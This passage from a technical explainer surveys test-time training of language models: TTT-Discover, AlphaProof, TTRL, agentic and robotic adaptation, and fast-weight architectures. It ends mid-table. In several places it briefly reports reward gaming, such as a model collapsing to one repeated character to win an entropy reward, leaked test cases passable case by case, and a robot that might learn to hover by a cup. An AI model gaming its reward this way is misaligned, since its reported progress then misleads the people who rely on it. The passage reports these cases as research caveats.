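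Two of the records are also weaker evidence for training, because careful search with frozen weights scored nearly as well. In the scheduling contest, TTT-Discover scored 0.005% higher than ALE-Agent, which had searched with stronger models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2. On the single-cell task, TTT-Discover scored 0.71, and OpenEvolve scored 0.70 with a frozen gpt-oss-120b. Test-time training was still useful, since it brought a fairly modest open model up to the level of much stronger ones.

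### How much of the gain comes from training

The gap between 1,161 and 5,390 microseconds is a poor measure of what training contributed, because TTT-Discover both trains the model and lets new attempts build on old ones, while plain sampling does neither. Yuksekgonul and colleagues separated the two effects by rerunning the TriMul task with parts of the method removed. The times below come from their own timing program, so they differ slightly from the official ones.

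| How the model is trained | Where attempts start | Best kernel (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | From scratch | 5,352 |
| Average reward | From scratch | 5,329 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | From scratch | 5,274 |
| Not at all | Stored solutions, chosen by PUCT | 2,061 |
| Average reward | Stored solutions, chosen by PUCT | 1,986 |
| Entropic, β fixed at 2 | Stored solutions, chosen by PUCT | 1,484 |
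| Entropic, adaptive β | Stored solutions, usually the best one | 1,329 |
| Entropic, adaptive β | Stored solutions, chosen by PUCT | 1,203 |

Reusing solutions made the best kernel 2.6 times as fast without any training. Training with the entropic objective then made it another 1.7 times as fast. The model beat the best human kernel, which ran in 1,371 microseconds, only after this training. With reuse alone, its best kernel was still much slower than the human one.

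Training alone achieved almost nothing. When every attempt starts from scratch, the model has to write a complete fast kernel within a single context window, and the updates evidently weren't enough for that. The choice of objective was also decisive, since ordinary training on the average reward improved the time with reuse by only 4%. Training helped when it was combined with search and aimed at the best attempt, so the experiment doesn't show that learning beats search in general.

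Each figure measures the best kernel from one run on a single task, so the results partly reflect luck. The researchers add that more tuning might have helped the weaker variants.

### Practising on easier or related problems

TTT-Discover depends on partial credit. A kernel that runs in 1,900 microseconds gets a higher reward than one that takes 2,000, so the model can learn long before it sets a record. A proof checker gives no partial credit because it only accepts or rejects a proof. If the model proves a theorem once in 100,000 attempts on average, 1,000 attempts have about a 1% chance of including a success, and without one the model has nothing to learn from.

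AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, got round this by training on variants of the problem it was trying to solve. It combines a language model with AlphaZero's search and training, and writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), the system first trained on millions of problems over several weeks. During the 2024 Olympiad it continued training, now on proofs of variants it had generated from the contest problems, until it found a full solution. Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe these variants as a curriculum of easier problems. If the model can prove an easier variant once in 20 attempts, 1,000 attempts give it about 50 correct proofs to learn from, and some of the techniques may carry over to the original.

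AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. A separate geometry program solved a fourth, for a total of 28 points, one below the gold-medal threshold. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, whereas contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. Google DeepMind published an article on the method in *Nature* in November 2025.

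This kind of practice took a lot of compute. *NanoProof* (2026) gives AlphaProof's reported compute budget for the test-time stage as 500 TPU-days per problem (a TPU is Google's AI chip). For a test set of 244 problems, that comes to 122,000 TPU-days, compared with 80,000 for the reinforcement learning that produced the general model.

*Aristotle* (2025) describes another theorem prover, which breaks a problem into lemmas, smaller statements that would help to prove it. The system attempts both the main problem and the lemmas. If the main problem is still unsolved, it retrains on records of those searches and tries again. With the same search budget, the retrained system solved some difficult problems that the original model had missed. Like AlphaProof's variants, the lemmas give the system something it can make progress on while it can't yet prove the main theorem.

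A system can also take its practice problems from an existing collection. In *Learning on the Job*, Hübotter, Diaz-Bone and colleagues (2025) call their version a test-time curriculum, or TTC-RL. They assembled about 265,000 tasks in mathematics, coding and general reasoning, each with a way to mark the answer. A selection program picks practice tasks that are close to the target questions in the model's internal representation but not too similar to one another. The model then trains on them with GRPO, making 16 attempts per task. Training doesn't use the answers to the target questions, so the method can work on a question that no program can mark, as long as a program can mark similar questions.

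The main experiments used Qwen3-8B, with its long reasoning mode switched off, and about 1,000 practice tasks per benchmark. AIME25 is a set of 30 questions from a mathematics competition, and CodeElo is a set of competitive programming problems.

| Share correct on a single attempt | AIME25 | CodeElo |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 23.3% | 13.7% |
| After training on 1,000 random tasks | 38.3% | 22.7% |
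| After training on 1,000 selected tasks | 41.7% | 29.3% |

Accuracy rose to about 1.8 times its starting level on AIME25 and 2.1 times on CodeElo. The share of questions that the model solved at least once in eight attempts also rose, from 40% to 62% on AIME25 and from 28% to 43% on CodeElo, which suggests that training did more than help the model succeed more often on questions it could already solve. But reinforcement learning on random tasks produced much of the same improvement. On AIME25, selecting relevant tasks added only 3.3 percentage points, equivalent to one question in 30. For a newer 4-billion-weight model, random tasks did slightly better on AIME25 than selected ones. On CodeElo, selection accounted for a larger part of the gain. All these figures are the highest scores reached during training, so they overstate the benefit of both kinds of training.

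Some of the apparent progress could come from learning to format answers as the marking program expects. Hübotter and colleagues estimated how much. Suppose a model initially gets 20% of questions marked correct and gives answers the program can read to 80%. If its reasoning is no better on the unreadable answers, it was right on at most 20/80 = 25% of all questions. If 40% are marked correct after training, at least 15 of the 20 points gained must come from better reasoning. For Qwen3-8B, the improvement was still substantial after this adjustment.

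In most of this work, the researchers trained one model for a whole benchmark, which is less specialised than training for one problem. They also tried a separate curriculum for each AIME25 question, and this did better than the shared one. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, separate curricula for biology, physics and chemistry made almost no difference. Nobody yet has a good rule for when more specialisation helps.

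### Keeping several approaches alive

Training on a single problem can narrow the search too early. Once one kind of solution gives the best scores, the update makes it more common, and the model stops producing others that might have led further. In *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026) reran TTT-Discover at small scale and grouped the working solutions into families by algorithm. By the last round, a single family made up 82% to 93% of them on each of four problems. The researchers attribute this to objectives that maximise average reward, but their baseline already used the entropic objective, which favours the best attempts. Favouring the best attempts evidently doesn't prevent the narrowing, and may speed it up once those attempts all look alike.

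Their remedy, UG-TTT, trains five adapters on the same frozen model and rewards attempts on which the adapters disagree. Plain uncertainty would be a poor guide, because a model can be unsure between two variable names that work equally well. The method therefore uses mutual information:

disagreement = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. If two adapters both give probabilities of 50% to each of two tokens, the averaged prediction and the separate predictions all have an entropy of 1 bit, so the disagreement is 0. If one adapter is certain of the first token and the other is certain of the second, the averaged prediction is still 50-50, with an entropy of 1 bit, but each separate prediction has an entropy of 0, so the disagreement is 1 bit. The training so far hasn't settled what the model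 should do at such a position, so there may be something to learn from exploring it.

The five adapters learn from the same attempts, and in early tests they became nearly identical within two or three rounds. The researchers added a loss term that pushes the adapters to respond to different features of the input. Without this term, disagreement between the adapters in the circle-packing task fell from 0.022 to 0.0000066, and the bonus had no effect.

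UG-TTT kept at least three families of solution in use on every problem. Its best score beat the baseline's on three of the four problems and was slightly lower on Erdős' problem. The gains were small, and the baseline was weak. Both methods used Qwen3-8B, with one run of only 384 attempts per problem. On the first autocorrelation inequality, UG-TTT improved the bound from about 1.567 to 1.561, while the full TTT-Discover run with gpt-oss-120b reached 1.503. UG-TTT matched the published level only in circle packing. Riaz and colleagues contrast its 384 attempts there with TTT-Discover's 25,600, but 25,600 is the length of the full run, and TTT-Discover may have reached the same packing much earlier.

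*CURIO* encourages variety more simply. When its prompt for Erdős' problem includes an existing program, the prompt also tells the model to try something structurally different.

### When updating the weights provably helps

The experiments don't explain why changing a model should be better than drawing more samples from it and filtering them. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2026) answer a simplified version of that question in *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling*. In their setup, the task is to sample one sequence of n tokens from a target distribution, which is the base model's distribution with each sequence reweighted by exp(score), the same exponential weighting as in the entropic objective. To guide the choice of tokens, an algorithm can query how promising any partial sequence is, but the answers may be wrong by up to a constant factor. They measure efficiency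 by the number of queries.

If the answers are inexact and we know nothing else about the target, every method needs roughly n² queries in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. That is about n times as many as with exact answers, where n queries would be enough because we could choose the tokens one by one. This result settled a question open since 2010.

The paper models test-time training as extra knowledge that the target belongs to a known class of distributions. This represents how changing a network's weights changes its behaviour on many inputs at once, in structured ways, so that what the model learns from one attempt is also relevant to others. If the class contains F distributions, the number of queries falls to about n × √(log F), for a fixed vocabulary and error factor. With n = 1,000 and log F = 100, that is about 10,000 queries instead of a million, ignoring constants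 and smaller factors.

A simplified version of the algorithm shows where the saving comes from. It starts with the average of all the candidate distributions and samples from it token by token, checking each partial sequence with a query. A query may show that the target gives a sequence at least twice the probability that the average does. At most half of the candidates can do this for any given sequence, so the algorithm discards the rest and continues with the average of those that remain. With 1,024 candidates, ten rounds of discarding are enough to identify the target. A method that never updates its starting distribution would face the same mismatch again on the next attempt.

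So in this setting, updating helps when the class is small enough for feedback on one attempt to rule out many possibilities. For an extremely large class, with log F around n⁴, the lower bound of roughly n² queries applies again. The theorem doesn't show that TTT-Discover's gradient steps reduce the number of queries in the same way. The algorithm in the proof has to go through every distribution in the class, which would be impossible for a real network, and it is designed to produce a fair sample from the target instead of one record-breaking solution.

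### What limits the method

Yuksekgonul and colleagues state that TTT-Discover currently applies only to problems with continuous rewards. They say the most important direction for future work is problems with sparse rewards, pass-or-fail rewards or no verifier. Practice on variants can help when rewards are sparse or pass-or-fail, but the variants must be easier and still relevant, and each needs a checker.

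The reward also has to measure what people want, because 50 rounds of training will favor whatever raises it. On the single-cell task, the researchers based the reward on one measure of error and gave a score of zero to any program that did too badly on a second. They trained on pancreas data and tested on blood and lung cells, which guards against a program that only fits one dataset. A biologist who reviewed the result still cautioned that better benchmark scores may not lead to new biological insight. Hübotter and colleagues found a more basic fault in the standard evaluation software for CodeElo and a related benchmark, which had put some of the secret test cases into the prompt as examples. A strong model could therefore pass by handling each case separately, so they removed the examples before running their experiments.

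The whole cost recurs with each new problem, so $500 is easier to justify for a kernel that will run millions of times than for a question that someone asks once. The $500 covers only the sampling and training, not running the code. In the mathematics tasks, each attempt could run its code for up to ten minutes, so 25,600 attempts could use as much as 178 days of processor time, spread over many machines.

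Training a model on one problem can also make it worse at others. After training on a curriculum for one benchmark, Hübotter and colleagues' models did very badly on unrelated ones. The researchers had deliberately left out the usual penalty for moving away from the original model, because each model only had to handle its target tasks. The decline is harmless if the adapter is discarded at the end and the solution doesn't depend on it. For example, anyone can check TTT-Discover's construction for Erdős' problem, a step function with 600 pieces, without the model that found it.

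## Learning when no checker can mark the answers

TTT-Discover and the systems that practise on related problems all need a program that can mark answers. Many questions have no such program, but a model can still answer the same question many times, and researchers can base a reward on how well its answers agree. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed that a language model can improve a great deal by training on this reward alone. The method works when the model's most common answer tends to be right, but it makes the model more consistently wrong when that answer tends to be wrong.

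### Rewarding agreement

TTRL starts from a set of questions without answers, such as a benchmark with its answer key removed. It repeats four steps for each question.

1. The model writes 64 solutions, and a program extracts the final answer from each.
2. The program treats the most common answer as correct.
3. It keeps 32 of the solutions and gives each a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.
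4. A GRPO update makes the matching solutions more likely, and the changed model casts the votes in the next round.

The researchers trained the model on each benchmark separately and then tested it on the same questions. AIME 2024 is an earlier edition of the 30-question competition described above, AMC is an easier competition, and MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Share correct on a single attempt | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before | After | Qwen3-8B, before | After |
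|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 12.9% | 40.2% | 26.9% | 46.7% |
| AMC | 35.6% | 68.1% | 57.8% | 69.1% |
| MATH-500 | 46.7% | 83.4% | 82.3% | 89.3% |
| GPQA (science) | 29.1% | 27.7% | 48.1% | 53.0% |

Before training, the 7-billion-weight model was right on 12.9% of single attempts at AIME questions, but its majority answer was right on 37% of the questions. Learning to give that majority answer every time would account for most of its improvement to 40.2% after training.

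On the other 63% of questions, the majority answer was wrong. Zuo and colleagues point out that most of the rewards were still right. Suppose the correct answer is 7, and ten attempts give 5, 5, 5, 7 and six other numbers. The program wrongly rewards the three 5s and wrongly gives the 7 nothing, but it correctly gives nothing to the six other errors. At the start of training on AIME, 92% of the rewards matched those a real answer key would have produced.

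That figure is less reassuring than it looks, because a highly accurate reward can still push a model towards a wrong answer. When a model is mostly wrong, most of the correct rewards are zeros. In the example, the update makes 5 more likely and 7 less likely, along with the other errors.

### When the majority is right

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each attempt independently gives the right one with probability 0.6. With five votes, the majority is right if three, four or five attempts are right:

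10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683

So the majority is right 68% of the time. That falls to 32% if each attempt is right with probability 0.4. At 68%, training usually rewards the right answer and makes the next vote more reliable, but at 32% it usually rewards the wrong answer and makes the next vote worse.

More votes widen the gap between the two figures, to about 95% and 5% with 65 votes. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that when there are two possible answers, extra votes reduce the effect of chance but can't correct a model that favours the wrong answer. The system generally can't detect this problem without outside information, because a large majority looks the same whether its answer is right or wrong. If all the attempts agree on a wrong answer,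 GRPO makes no update, so training on that question can't correct the error.

When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win with well under half the votes if the wrong votes are scattered. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and the untrained model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its answers. GPQA questions have four options, so wrong answers match much more often. The 7-billion-weight model's initial accuracy on GPQA was only slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, which may be why voting didn't help it.

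The model also needs to have some relevant knowledge already. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each level separately. Accuracy rose by 45 percentage points on the easiest level and by 17 on the hardest. Poor settings can also make training fail. For example, if the sampling temperature is too low, the model's attempts are too similar.

Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers or option letters. Two good explanations of the same idea rarely match word for word. *Right Question is Already Half the Answer* (2025) instead groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups.

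### Rewarding confidence

That measure extends an older method called entropy minimisation, which trains a model to be more confident. For example, moving a model's probabilities for two answers from 60% and 40% to 90% and 10% lowers the entropy from 0.97 bits to 0.47. Like voting, lowering the entropy favours whichever answer is already ahead, even when that answer is false.

Tent, the image-recognition method mentioned earlier, adapts a classifier to unfamiliar images by lowering the entropy of its predictions. Niu and colleagues note that this assumes confident predictions are usually correct. A classifier can also reach zero entropy by putting every image in the same class with full confidence. SHOT, another method, guards against this by lowering the entropy of each prediction while raising the entropy of the average prediction across a batch, which keeps the predicted classes varied.

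Language models have the same weakness. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains on five mathematics and science benchmarks with low entropy as the only reward. But in an experiment in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), a model trained this way soon produced the same character for every prompt, which earns a nearly perfect entropy reward. Rewarding a different measure of confidence, self-certainty, avoided this collapse in the same experiment. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), entropy is a useful signal only if the model already gives good solutions a reasonable probability and its confidence correlates with correctness on the questions at hand.

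### Repairing the reward

Niu and colleagues list several attempts to keep TTRL from reinforcing common errors. One is to bring in outside evidence. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) use a second language model to turn each solution's calculations into a Python program, which they run. If the program's result matches the solution's answer, that solution gets five votes instead of one. For example, if six solutions agree on a wrong answer and none passes the check, while four give the right answer and two of them pass, the right answer wins by 12 votes to 6.

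The check can be wrong because the second model can translate a solution badly. It was right only about 73% of the time, and giving verified solutions extra votes worked better than discarding every unverified one. With a very weak checking model, the weighted votes were less stable than ordinary majority votes.

Other repairs use the model's outputs more carefully. DARE, which Du, Huang and Li (2026) describe in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, rewards every answer based on its share of the votes and the model's confidence in it, with a bonus for rare but confident answers. A correct answer with four votes then earns some reward even if a wrong one has seven. SCOPE, which Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Majority Voting*, weights each vote by the model's average confidence over the steps of the solution. It also splits the solutions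 into subgroups that can have different target answers, so that training doesn't settle on one answer too early.

Yu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Math Reasoning*, found that the full version of GRPO gives the most weight per solution to the least reliable majorities. It divides each reward's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. If 24 of 32 solutions match the majority answer, each of them counts as +0.58, but if only 4 match, each counts as +2.65. This weighting makes sense with a real answer key, because a rare success is worth learning from, but when the answer is chosen by voting, a small majority mainly shows that the model is unsure.

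Their method, DDRL, therefore counts every match as +1 and every mismatch as −1. It also leaves out answers that appear moderately often, which are the hardest to classify as right or wrong, and finishes with ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own majority answers. The table compares the four repairs on AIME 2024. All four use the same 1.5-billion-weight mathematics model, which scored about 8% before this training.

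| Method | What it changes | Ordinary TTRL | With the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARE | Rewards all answers by vote share and confidence | 15.8% | 19.8% |
| Tool verification | Gives checked solutions more votes | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| SCOPE | Weights votes by confidence, uses subgroups | 16.5% | 22.5% |
| DDRL | Filters answers, fixes update sizes, adds fine-tuning | 15.8% | 25.0% |

One AIME question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so this ranking isn't reliable. DDRL's result also depends heavily on its last stage, fine-tuning. Filtering raised the score to 17.3%, fixed update sizes raised it to 20.2%, and the final fine-tuning added the rest. On two other models, the final fine-tuning added almost nothing.

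Only tool verification adds information from outside the model, and it made the biggest difference where voting failed. Liao and colleagues tested this on logic puzzles about two characters, each of whom either always lies or always tells the truth. The untrained model solved 52.1% of them, and ordinary TTRL lowered this to 48.6%. When a logic solver checked the solutions during training, the model solved 78.5%. But a logic solver is a checker, so this method partly returns to the verifier rewards of the previous section.

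### Agents that train on their own actions

An agent can also train in the middle of a task. In *No Time Like the Present*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) update an adapter every five steps to make the model better at predicting a piece of recent text. This text can be the agent's latest reasoning and action, the latest observation from its environment, or a summary of progress so far. The training uses no reward, and the adapter lasts until the task ends.

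The agent's actions determine what it writes and sees, that text becomes its training data, and each update affects what it does next. While the agent keeps finding new things, the updates can help it remember them. But if it is looking for a mug and keeps trying to open a locked cabinet, training on that text makes it more likely to try again, because the update doesn't depend on whether the action worked. The agent then tries the cabinet again, and the next update reinforces the action further.

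Their method, Agentic Test-Time Training (aTTT), reduces the effect of repeated text. Each token's loss is multiplied by

weight = the larger of 0.05 and 1 / (1 + earlier appearances)

To weight a token, the program counts how often each three-token sequence containing it has appeared in earlier updates and uses the highest count. A phrase that has appeared three times gets a quarter of the weight of a new one. The name of a newly found object gets full weight, even in the middle of a familiar sentence.

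The researchers tested aTTT with Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, a set of 140 text-based household tasks with a limit of 50 steps each.

| Method | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| No training | 50.7% |
| Training once, before the task starts | 52.4% |
| Training on the agent's own text, all tokens equal | 53.1% |
| aTTT on the agent's own text | 55.7% |
| aTTT on summaries | 54.3% |
| The same summaries in the context, no training | 49.3% |
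| A penalty on repeated words, no training | 49.7% |

The gain over no training is about three times its standard error. The gain from down-weighting alone is 2.6 points, about as large as its standard error, so it could be due to chance. But aTTT also beat equal weighting in all nine combinations of three models and three kinds of text. In failed episodes, equal weighting moved the model further from its original behaviour, with a KL divergence above 2.0, compared with less than 0.5 for aTTT.

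On SWE-bench Lite, where agents fix reported bugs in real software, aTTT raised the success rate from 35.6% to 38.4% for the 9-billion-weight model and from 57.8% to 62.7% for a 27-billion-weight model. The ALFWorld runs took 1.9 times as long as runs without training. Down-weighting also doesn't measure whether new text is useful, and the best kind of text to train on differed between models.

### Measuring progress in a robot's task

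Training on text treats a useful action and a useless one alike if both are new. TT-VLA, a robot-control method from Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, uses a signal that can distinguish them. A VLA, or vision-language-action model, takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. TT-VLA estimates after each step how much of the task is complete, on a scale from 0 to 1, and sets

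reward = progress now − progress one step earlier

If the robot moves a cup closer to a shelf and the estimate rises from 0.30 to 0.45, the reward is +0.15. If the cup then slips and the estimate falls to 0.35, the reward is −0.10. Repeating a movement that achieves nothing earns zero. A reward for final success would arrive too late to help, because the robot has to adapt during its only attempt. Many reinforcement-learning methods also train a network to predict future rewards. One attempt provides too little data for that, so TT-VLA updates the policy directly from the step-by-step rewards.

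Liu and colleagues report higher task success in unfamiliar situations, both in simulation and on real robots. The method still has no independent check of success, and Niu and colleagues note that it needs a reliable measure of progress. For example, if the progress estimate rises whenever the gripper is near the cup, the robot may learn to hover there without picking up the cup.

### New ability or sharper use of old ability

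Researchers disagree about whether training without a checker can teach a model anything new. Sceptics think it only sharpens the model, making it more likely to give answers that it already gives some of the time. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) takes this view of rewards that a model generates for itself, and describes early gains followed by collapse.

There is good evidence for sharpening. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) reports that a few training steps on a single unlabelled question matched or beat reinforcement learning with large amounts of supervision. One question without an answer can hardly teach a model much new mathematics, and the paper attributes the gain to better use of existing knowledge. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes a related method that lowers entropy while the model is running, without changing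 any weights. The aTTT experiments also support sharpening, since the largest gains came on long tasks that the model could often solve but sometimes lost track of.

Some of the improvement may not come from better reasoning. On the easiest MATH-500 problems, TTRL cut the average solution from 2,339 tokens to 624. The limit was 3,072 tokens, so the untrained model may often have run out before it gave an answer. In experiments by Liao and colleagues, TTRL raised Qwen3-4B's score on AIME 2024 from 0% to 36.4%, although the model could already solve half of MATH-500. A jump that large suggests it learned to finish its answers in the expected form.

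The best evidence on the other side is that a trained model can outperform the votes it learned from. If TTRL only taught a model to repeat its original majority answers, the model could not become more accurate than those answers. Zuo and colleagues found that after training, a 1.5-billion-weight model's single attempts on AMC scored more than 20 points higher than its original 16-vote majority. Its majority answers also improved during training. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-weight model learned almost as well from its own votes as from the real answers, and training on one benchmark improved its scores on others.

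The first of these results may depend on the test settings. For the same small model, Liao and colleagues compared TTRL with voting over 16 answers from a frozen version. Voting scored higher on AIME (19.2% to 15.8%), about the same on AMC (49.4% to 48.9%), and lower on MATH-500 (65.0% to 73.0%). But TTRL used much less compute per question, because the trained model needs only one attempt.

Beating the original majority vote doesn't rule out sharpening either. Suppose a solution takes 20 steps and the model gets each one right 80% of the time. It solves the whole problem in about 1% of attempts, and a wrong answer could easily win the vote. If practice on other problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, the model succeeds in 36% of attempts. Voting can now reliably solve a problem that the model almost always failed before, even though the model has learned no new kind of step.

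A stricter test would use problems that the untrained model never solves in thousands of attempts. Majority voting can't reward a right answer that no attempt produces, so any first success would have to come from what the model learned on other questions.

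## Models that store what they read in their weights

The aTTT agent described above stopped every five steps to train an adapter on recent text. Some newer architectures build this kind of training into reading, updating their fast weights as text comes in.

The main attraction of fast weights is that they need less computation on long texts. A standard language model reads its cache of all earlier tokens for each new one, so each token takes more computation as the text gets longer. Fast weights stay the same size however long the text is, which keeps the computation per token constant but also means they can't hold every detail.

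### Does attention already train a model?

Before building such systems, researchers asked whether ordinary frozen models already do something similar. Most language models are transformers, stacks of blocks that each contain an attention layer and a multilayer perceptron (MLP). For each token, the attention layer computes three vectors (lists of numbers) called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and adds up their values, giving more weight to closer matches. The MLP then processes each token separately.

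Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a simplified attention layer can produce the same output as a gradient step. Suppose the context gives two examples of an unknown rule, 1 → 2 and 2 → 4, and the model has to predict the output for 3. One way is to fit a small model, output = w × input, starting from w = 0. With a learning rate of 0.4, one gradient step on half the mean squared error gives

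w = 0.4/2 × (1 × 2 + 2 × 4) = 2

so the prediction is 6. An attention layer can reach 6 without ever computing w. It uses the example inputs as keys, the outputs as values and the new input as the query:

0.4/2 × ((3 × 1) × 2 + (3 × 2) × 4) = 6

Both calculations add up the same products and differ only in the order of multiplication. When the researchers trained a single layer of this kind on many regression problems, it matched the gradient step almost perfectly. The layer had no softmax, the step that normally makes the attention weights add up to 1. The researchers expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

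Transformers may learn from their context using algorithms other than gradient descent, even for regression. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, proved that transformers can also carry out ridge regression, which calculates the best-fitting weights directly, with a penalty on large ones. On noiseless problems, their trained 16-layer model agreed closely with exact least squares and much less well with one gradient step. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) argues that transformers learn a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss as well as its gradient.

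Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that none of this establishes what a real language model does. The models in these experiments were trained only on regression problems, whereas a language model is trained on ordinary text. At the size of LLaMA-7B, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would need key and query matrices in which more than 99.99% of the entries are zero, and the real matrices are far less sparse. The order of the examples also affects a language model's predictions, while a gradient step on their average loss is the same in any order. This doesn't rule out updates on one example at a time, which do depend on order. But Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on the examples and found that this changed its predictions differently from putting the same examples in the context.

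A later result covers any transformer, but it claims less. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, proved that the effect of a context on a block's output is the same as that of a particular change to the MLP's weights. Let a be the vector that reaches the MLP without the context, and a + δ the vector with it. The equivalent change is

ΔW = (W·δ) × aᵀ / |a|²

For example, let W = (3, 1) and a = (1, 0), and suppose the context changes the vector to (1, 2). The original weights then give 3 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 5. The formula gives ΔW = (2, 0), and the changed weights (5, 1) also give 5 for the original vector (1, 0).

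The model never makes this change, and Dherin and colleagues state that the hardware doesn't compute it. They also state that its resemblance to gradient descent follows from algebra, because any series of additions can be written as gradient steps on a suitable loss. The change also differs from token to token. If another token's vector is (0, 1) without the context and (1, 1) with it, the correct output is 4, but the changed weights (5, 1) give 1 without the context. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues extended the proof to current designs in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025). They reproduced the behaviour of Gemma 3 models almost exactly without the context, but had to recalculate the weights for every token. A single change used for every token can only approximate the effect of the context. Dherin and colleagues achieved such an approximation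 for a one-layer model on regression problems.

### Fast weights and the delta rule

Systems with fast weights do make such a change and keep it for later tokens. The idea dates from the 1980s. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, showed that attention without softmax is equivalent to a design from the early 1990s, in which a slow network learns by gradient descent to write into the weights of a fast one. Each write adds target × keyᵀ to a matrix W, and multiplying W by a key retrieves what is stored there. They replaced this simple addition with a version of the delta rule, which corrects what the memory already holds:

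new W = W + rate × (target − W·key) × keyᵀ

The bracket is the difference between what the memory should return for this key and what it returns now. The update is one gradient step on half the squared error, so each write trains the memory slightly.

In this example, a memory with two weights and a rate of 0.5 stores the target 2 twice under one key, and then the target 0 under another.

| Key | Target | Returned before the update | Error | W after the update |
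|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 | (1, 0) |
| (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 1 | (1.5, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0 | 0.9 | −0.9 | (1.23, −0.36) |

After two updates, the key (1, 0) returns 1.5, and further repetitions would bring it closer to 2. Plain addition would have reached 2 after two updates and overshot to 3 after a third. But storing something under the key (0.6, 0.8) lowers what (1, 0) returns from 1.5 to 1.23 because the two keys overlap, an effect called interference. The key (0, 1) would have caused none because it is at right angles to (1, 0). However, a memory has room for only as many keys at right angles to each other as it has inputs, so one with 1,000 inputs has room for 1,000, and a long text contains far more than that to store.

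In a real model, the slow network computes the key, the target and the rate for each token, so training can teach it what to write and how strongly. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) describes several efficient architectures, including Mamba 2 and Gated DeltaNet, as fast-weight systems with different update rules.

### Layers that train as they read

W can be more than a single matrix. *Learning to (Learn at Test Time)* (2024) introduced TTT layers, whose memory is a small model, either linear or a two-layer MLP. Training uses two loops. The inner loop updates the layer's fast weights as it reads a sequence, and the outer loop trains the rest of the network to make those updates useful. As *One-Minute Video Generation with Test-Time Training* (2025) explains, the inner loop also runs after deployment, so the layer's fast weights change differently for each input. Networks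 with these layers kept improving their predictions as the context grew, while Mamba, a competing architecture with a fixed-size memory, stopped improving after 16,000 tokens.

Titans follows a similar design and adds explicit mechanisms for retaining information. *Nested Learning* (2025) generalises the idea by treating a whole model as a set of learning processes that update at different speeds, with pre-training among the slowest and in-context learning among the fastest. Its Hope architecture combines a self-modifying version of Titans with memories that range from short-term to long-term. *Nested Learning* reports less forgetting on the tasks it tested, but states that forgetting remains unsolved in general, because a network of limited capacity must lose some information to make room for more.

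### TTT-E2E: next-token training on the context

Most of these layers learn to return a value when given its key, but it isn't obvious that this is the right training goal for a language model. In *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*, Tandon, Dalal and colleagues (2025) instead train the fast weights to predict the next token, as the language model itself is trained to do. Their method, TTT-E2E, starts from a transformer with sliding-window attention, in which each token can attend only to the most recent 8,000 or so tokens. It reads a long text as follows.

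1. The model processes a batch of about 1,000 tokens and predicts each one from those before it.
2. It computes the average loss on these predictions and takes one gradient step.
3. The step changes only the MLPs in the last quarter of the blocks. Each of these blocks also has a second MLP that stays fixed, to protect knowledge from pre-training.
4. The model processes the next batch with the changed weights.

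The window has to be at least as long as a batch, because the fast weights don't yet reflect the earlier tokens of the current batch. The number of updated layers determines how much the model can store. In a 24-layer model with 760 million weights, updating one or three layers wasn't enough to keep up with full attention on longer texts. Updating six was enough, and updating 12 brought almost no further benefit.

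An older technique, dynamic evaluation, also trained language models on the text they were reading. But it started from weights that developers had optimised for a frozen model, which aren't necessarily the best weights to start learning from. Suppose a model has a single weight w and is used on two kinds of document, with losses of w²/2 and (w − 3)². Without updates, the lowest average loss is 1.5, at w = 2. Now suppose the model takes one gradient step on each document, with a learning rate of 0.5.

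| Starting weight | Average loss before the step | Average loss after the step |
|---|---|---|
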